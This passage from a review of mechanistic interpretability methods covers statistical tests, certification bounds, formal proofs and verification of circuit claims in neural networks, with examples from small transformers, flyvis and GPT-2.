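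A positive control showed that the method can detect separate mechanisms when they exist. The researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorized answer, depending on the first token. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that copying and recall used different components. Their circuits had a similarity of only 0.21, and the connections specific to one task did not help with the other. Without this control, the main result might have meant only that the method always finds a single mechanism.

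The evidence for one mechanism is good but has gaps. A small accuracy advantage of 0.016 to 0.029 remained on the original frequency. It disappeared under zero ablation, but the larger models then performed close to chance, which would have made an advantage hard to detect. The study compared connections between whole components, so it could have missed differences between features inside a component. It also doesn't show whether a model contains several complete routes or one route with interchangeable parts. Researchers would have to ablate several of the circuits to find out.

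The study also found that a common way of testing circuits is too lenient. Many researchers keep every connection that leaves a selected component, including connections outside the circuit. In tests of the connections shared by all conditions, this raised accuracy by 0.22 to 0.85 compared with keeping only those connections.

### One task in fifty models

Separately trained networks can also differ from each other, even with the same wiring and the same task. The later experiments in *FlyHack* show this in 50 such versions of flyvis. Two families of cell, T4 and T5, detect motion in real flies. When Dhawan silenced their output in flyvis, 40 versions matched their normal behaviour on at most two of the eight clips, but two versions still passed. The claim that "flyvis needs T4 and T5" is therefore true of most versions and false of a few. Even in the 40, silencing these cells cuts off part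 of the input to the layer that outputs motion estimates, so the poor results don't show that the rest of the circuit depends on T4 and T5.

Dhawan also searched for small sets of cell types that preserve the direction tuning of T4 and T5, and found them in 25 of the 50 versions. Dhawan then checked whether six of these sets also kept the difference between the responses to a cell's preferred direction and to its opposite between half and twice its normal size, a criterion the original test did not include. Only two of the six did.

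These differences count against generalizing from one trained network to all networks with the same design. They are not a case of non-identifiability, since each version may have a single correct explanation. Dhawan recommends that researchers making a mechanistic claim state the family of models, the intervention, the units that make up the circuit, and the trained network for which it holds.

### When rival explanations matter

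Some rival explanations are partial descriptions of the same thing. The invented neuron that looks like both an OR gate and an AND gate counts how many of its inputs are 1, and each label leaves out half of that. The same may be true of the copying circuits. But the two algorithms for XOR can't both be complete descriptions of the same neurons, because they take different intermediate steps and so predict different results when an experimenter changes one of those steps.

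A pragmatist can reply that an explanation does not have to be unique as long as we can use it to predict and control what the network does. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* takes this reply seriously and draws a comparison with classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that posit different entities but make identical predictions. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the two formulations agree about every experiment, whereas rival explanations of a network may agree only about the experiments already run.

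*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example of rival circuits that explain the same behaviour. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Each component reproduces the output when the other is ablated to 0, so an ordinary faithfulness test accepts three circuits: A alone, B alone, and both together. An engineer who trusted the circuit with only A would expect to disable the behaviour by deleting A, but the network would still produce the same output through B.

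Setting one component to 1 while the input is 0 separates the three circuits:

| Experiment, with input 0 | Network's output | Prediction of "A only" | Prediction of "B only" | Prediction of "A and B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both components remains. Choosing the simplest explanation would have meant rejecting it in favour of A or B, with no basis for choosing between those two because they play the same role in the network. Simplicity helps more when the explanation has too much freedom, as with the unrestricted mappings. When several routes through the network are each sufficient, researchers need to run more kinds of intervention.

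Adding interventions can only reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly, but more than one may remain. Both XOR algorithms had already passed interchange interventions. The example with A and B is also easy because its designers knew where the two routes were. In a large network, a second route may operate only on some inputs, and nobody knows beforehand which intervention would reveal it. Until someone finds that intervention, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* advises researchers to report all the explanations that fit. Researchers who had run only the faithfulness test on the network with two components could honestly report that either route is sufficient, but not that A is the circuit.

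## Statistical tests and proofs of circuit claims

A faithfulness score is an average over a sample of prompts, so it would differ somewhat with another sample. A score showing that a circuit preserves 87% of a network's performance therefore does not show how likely that claim is to be wrong. Researchers can use statistical tests to give such a claim an error rate. For some very small networks, they can instead prove a statement about every possible input.

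### Three tests for an ideal circuit

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues start from three properties of an ideal circuit: it does the task as well as the full network, the network can't do the task without it, and it contains no unnecessary connections. They treat the network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and a circuit as a subset of the edges between them. To run a circuit alone, they replace the value carried by every other edge with its value on a similar prompt, for example one that mentions a different year.

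For each property they state a null hypothesis, an assumption that they keep unless the data make it implausible:

| Ideal property | Null hypothesis | Procedure | If the data reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works as well as the network | On a random prompt, the circuit has a 40–60% chance of outscoring the network | Count how often it does | The two are not equivalent |
| The network can't do the task without it | The scores of the remaining network are unrelated to those of the full network | Shuffle the pairing of the scores and see whether the real pairing shows a stronger relation | The rest still contains information about the task |
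| No unnecessary edges | Removing this edge matters more than removing at least 90% of irrelevant edges | Compare it with edges from random paths added to the circuit | The edge is unnecessary |

The last test requires irrelevant edges. Nobody knows which edges of a circuit are irrelevant, so Shi and colleagues add random paths and assume that these contribute nothing.

They tested six published circuits. Two belong to small transformers compiled from known programs, and both fitted the ideal well. Researchers had found the other four in trained transformers. The induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, passed the second and third tests. A circuit that predicts variable names in Python documentation passed only the third. The indirect-object circuit and the "greater-than" circuit, which completes phrases like "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year, passed none.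 These last two are in GPT-2 small, while the induction and Python documentation circuits are in toy models.

Shi and colleagues tested how much of each circuit was unnecessary by removing edges one at a time, starting with those that mattered least. The indirect-object circuit could lose about 20% of its edges, and the greater-than circuit about half, with little effect on faithfulness. These circuits are still far from arbitrary, since both were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network's edges.

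A circuit passes the first two tests when the data fail to reject the null hypothesis, so having less data makes passing easier. Suppose a circuit outscores the network on 65 of 100 prompts. If the true rate were 60%, the edge of the permitted range, a result at least this high would occur about 18% of the time, so the circuit passes. With 650 of 1,000 prompts, the same percentage, the chance is below 0.1%, and the circuit fails. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often these tests miss a real difference. The first test also ignores the size of each difference, so a circuit would pass if it scored slightly above the network on half the prompts and far below it on the other half.

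### Checking the results early

Researchers often watch a score while an experiment runs and stop once it looks good. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't allow for this, because every look is another chance to be misled by luck. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers a remedy for any score between 0 and 1, including many faithfulness and patching scores. If the researcher fixes the number of runs in advance, a standard formula gives

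runs needed = ln(2/δ) / (2 × margin²)

Here δ is the accepted chance of error. With δ = 0.05 and a margin of 2 percentage points, the researcher needs about 4,600 runs. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that remain valid together however often the researcher checks the results. After 4,600 runs, the simplest version has a margin of about 4.8 points, more than twice as large. A version that gives narrower intervals when scores vary little reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of 10 to 30 in Asiaee's experiments.

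The researcher must also declare which prompts and interventions the score averages over. A circuit may score well when each internal variable has a 10% chance of being swapped and badly when the chance is 50%, so claims about its performance at the two rates are different claims. Asiaee allows researchers to look for failures during the test as long as they correct for it. If they try one kind of intervention four times as often as they declared, each of its results counts a quarter as much.

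### The price of certainty

Some claims take far more trials to establish than others, and some are beyond the reach of a given experiment. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, give a rule that covers both cases. For any claim, one can imagine all the networks of which it is false. The hardest one to rule out is the one whose results in the experiment would look most like those of the real network. The information distance, D, measures how much evidence an average trial provides against that network when the experimenter chooses the trials as well as possible. If α is the accepted chance of certifying a false claim, then

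average number of trials ≥ ln(1/α) / D

With α = 0.05, ln(1/α) is about 3.0, so a distance of 0.02 per trial requires at least 3.0/0.02, or about 150 trials. A distance of 0.002 requires at least about 1,500. These minimums apply to any procedure that is sure to certify the claim eventually.

If the distance is zero, no number of trials is enough. He and colleagues built a network with feedback loops and a simple chain without them that give the same output for every input, measured after a fixed delay. An experimenter who only sets inputs and reads outputs at that delay can never tell the two apart. Recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

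For many circuit claims, the distance depends on how close a success rate is to a threshold. Suppose the claim is that an intervention on certain heads succeeds more than 90% of the time. The nearest case that would make it false is a rate of exactly 90%. For a true rate p and a threshold t, the distance is

D = p × ln(p/t) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − t))

The minimum is about 180 trials if the true rate is 95% (D is about 0.017) and about 5,200 if it is 91% (D is about 0.0006). Both claims are true, but the second takes nearly 30 times as many trials to certify.

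### Audits of language models

He and colleagues applied this to claims that a small set of attention heads carries the answer to a task. In each trial on the indirect-object task, they used an interchange intervention, replacing the chosen heads' outputs at the last token with those from a prompt that repeats the other name. The trial succeeded if the model then ranked that prompt's answer above the original one.

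They audited seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters on up to three tasks: the indirect-object task, recalling capital cities and answering multiple-choice questions. They first searched for promising sets of heads and estimated their success rates in a pilot. Before running the real trials, they registered each claim, such as "at most three heads are enough at a threshold of 90%", along with a prediction of how many interventions the test would need. They certified 220 of the 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. For 89% of the certified claims, the number of interventions fell within the predicted range.

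The audits show that researchers can estimate the resources needed to test a circuit claim beforehand and then keep to a stated error rate. The high success rate does not mean that most circuit claims are true, because the pilot included only claims that were probably true and practical to test. The three claims that failed remain open, since the procedure can certify a claim but cannot refute one.

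The usual practice is much less reliable near a threshold. In GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture, He and colleagues computed the exact success rates over 2,048 pairs of prompts, so they knew which claims were false. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, estimates from 100 prompts supported it 38% of the time, and estimates from 2,000 prompts supported it 16% of the time. The certificates supported no such claim in 3,600 audits. Chance alone can explain the errors. A set of heads with a true success rate of 89.5% will succeed on at least 91 of 100 random prompts, and so appear to exceed 90%, about 39% of the time.

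Showing that no pair of heads is enough takes more work than showing that some set of three is, because every pair has to be ruled out, whereas a single working set of three settles the other claim. For the models in which He and colleagues tested all pairs, that took between 100,000 and 330,000 interventions. Where they could show both that a set was enough and that no smaller set was, they knew the exact number of heads required. Recalling capitals took exactly two heads in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but exactly three in a smaller and a larger model of the same family, though all three models were almost perfectly accurate.

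The number of heads needed can also differ between training runs of the same model. He et al. compared ten runs of Pythia-160M that differed only in their random seed. All ten were 91–99% accurate on the indirect-object task. At a threshold of 90%, two runs needed one head, four needed two and three needed three. In the remaining run no pair was enough, and the smallest set they found had five heads. Success rates just above or below the threshold could explain some of these differences, but not all of them, because in one run a single head was enough on 99.4% of prompts, while in another the best head was enough on only 23.6%.

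A certificate shows that a set of components carries a variable, here the information that determines the answer, but not what each component computes. GPT-2 small needs only three heads by this measure, whereas the circuit Wang and colleagues described has 26. The two results are compatible because the three heads' replacement outputs come from a run in which the rest of the network has already computed which name is repeated. The certificate also covers only sampling error. If an intervention succeeds through a pathway that the network does not normally use, more trials will not reveal it.

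### Checking every step

Testing what the components compute requires an explanation that specifies every intermediate step. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, treat such an explanation as a program and compare it with the network stage by stage. The researcher has to supply two translations, one from activations to the program's symbols and one from symbols back to activations. A valid explanation must then satisfy four conditions, which they call axioms:

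| Axiom | What has to match at each stage |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The network's translated state and the program's state, when both have run from the start |
| Component equivalence | The same two states, when the program receives the network's translated state from the stage before |
| Prefix replaceability | The network's final answer before and after the program replaces every stage so far |
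| Component replaceability | The network's final answer before and after the program replaces this stage alone |

The tests of whole prefixes are necessary because errors can add up. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the complete explanation could be wrong on as many as half of them.

Each axiom has an error rate, the share of inputs on which the match fails. Palumbo and colleagues report the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for this rate, so the reported rate is above zero even when the match never fails in testing. When one part of an explanation matched the network on all 80,000 test inputs, they reported an error rate of 0.0000374.

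The main example is a two-layer transformer that solves the logic puzzle 2-SAT. Given a formula such as "(A or B) and (B or not C)", the network has to determine whether any choice of true and false for the letters makes every bracket true. The network is right 99.76% of the time. According to the explanation, the first layer groups the symbols into brackets, and 34 neurons in the second layer evaluate the formula under different choices of true and false. The network answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active.

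Palumbo and colleagues compared two descriptions of the 34 neurons. In the simple one, a neuron activates if any choice on its list satisfies the formula. In the detailed one, some choices can also suppress a neuron.

| Description | Internal state does not match | Final answer changes when the program replaces the stages so far |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| Detailed | 18.2% | 1.3% |

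The simple description predicts which neurons are active less accurately but preserves the answer better, so a researcher who tested only the answers would have chosen it.

The test result also depends on the translations. Palumbo and colleagues gave each active neuron a value of 2 when turning symbols back into activations, although they counted any value above 0.5 as active. Without this boost, the share of changed answers rose to 13.5% for the simple description and 24.9% for the detailed one. A failure can therefore result from a poor translation even if the explanation is right.

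A second example shows that the result can depend on how the researcher chooses to compare internal states. Nanda and colleagues had studied a small transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. They explained that it represents the numbers as angles and combines them with trigonometric formulas. Palumbo and colleagues tested this explanation using two rules for comparing the internal states of its second step. When they treated two states as equal whenever they had the same effect on what followed, they found no mismatches. When they instead rounded the step's values to one decimal place, the error rate was 1, the worst possible. The first rule is more lenient because it ignores differences that don't affect the answer, but it also makes the internal comparison less informative. Both networks are tiny, and the method as they applied it needs an explanation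 of the entire computation, which nobody has for a large language model.

### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

All these tests rely on samples. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that, for small enough circuits, claims about behaviour become "questions of mathematical reasoning". Gross, Agrawal and colleagues applied a version of this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average.

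One can prove a network's accuracy by running it on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. This requires no understanding of the network and quickly becomes impossible as inputs get longer. An explanation of how the network works allows a shorter proof. In these networks, the single attention head gives each number n about 3.4 times as much attention as n − 1 and then copies what it attends to, so the largest number usually dominates the output.

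Suppose the input is 5, 9, 40, 12. The head outputs a weighted average over the four positions, so if the network answers correctly on 5, 5, 40, 12 and on 9, 9, 40, 12, it also answers correctly on the original input, which mixes the two. The proof therefore only needs to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Grouping small numbers together and assuming the worst case for each group can shorten the proof further.

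| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof assumes the most harmful values. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that uses the worst possible replacement instead of zero or an average. An inaccurate explanation therefore makes the guarantee low but never false. The 70.2% guarantee allows for mistakes that the short proof can't rule out, even if the network rarely makes them.

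The proof establishes the network's accuracy, not its mechanism. Running the network on every input would guarantee its accuracy perfectly without explaining how it works. An explanation gains support when it shortens the proof without weakening the guarantee too much. Gross and colleagues found some evidence that more accurate explanations give better guarantees. Several proofs treated attention as depending on a single direction, the size of the number, and their guarantees tended to be higher in networks where this was closer to the truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore recommend compact proofs for assessing the accuracy and simplicity of mechanistic explanations obtained by other methods.

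The main obstacle to proofs is that small errors accumulate. Suppose an explanation is off by 0.001 in the first layer, and each of the next ten layers could double the error. In the worst case it grows to 0.001 × 2¹⁰, or about 1. In a real network such errors may mostly cancel out, but a proof would have to include a reason why. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even with one layer. When they approximated each of the matrices that determine attention separately, the guarantee became worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up, and suggest settling for estimates of typical behaviour instead of worst-case proofs. The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work, also wants to verify networks by understanding them. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, which it published, proposes doing this with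 mathematical explanations instead of ones in ordinary language.

Gross and colleagues also had to devise their proofs by hand for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to construct a proof from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with a single set of features. In principle, this method would work for any network with a crosscoder. So far, its guarantees are meaningful only within single MLP layers. For a complete model, even a small one with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the errors are too large for the proof to guarantee anything.

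### Automatic verification

Existing programs can prove statements about all inputs within a small range, for example that no slight change to a photograph will alter a classifier's answer. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used one to search for circuits in small image networks. They accepted a circuit only if the program proved that the circuit's output stayed close to the full network's for every slightly altered version of the chosen images.

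Depending on the dataset, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits that an ordinary search had selected on sampled images met this standard. All the circuits from the new search necessarily met it, and they were only slightly larger. But each took between 3 and 50 minutes to find, compared with less than a second for the ordinary search.

Hadad and colleagues also show why testing the parts of a circuit one at a time can make it seem as small as possible when it isn't. For example, a network might take inputs A and B, each 0 or 1, and output A. A circuit for it might contain three components that output A, B and B, and a final step that gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The two Bs cancel, so the answer is correct. Removing A or just one B can make the answer wrong, so every component appears necessary. Yet removing both Bs leaves a smaller circuit that still works. The minimality test of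 Shi and colleagues, which removes single edges, could miss this kind of redundancy.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verified how closely sparse autoencoders and similar replacement networks match a language model's real activations when someone rewords a sentence. In one layer of GPT-2, retraining the autoencoder for this purpose reduced the guaranteed worst-case error by about 90%. Even so, they could prove for only two or three of the 20 most active features that no permitted rewording would displace them. GPT-2 itself may be partly responsible, because replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction in 21% of cases.

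Current verifiers can't propagate a set of possible sentences through a whole language model. Ladner and Althoff therefore ran reworded sentences through the model, collected the activations at each layer, and verified the region those activations enclosed. Their guarantee holds for every point in that region, but a rewording they did not try could produce activations outside it.
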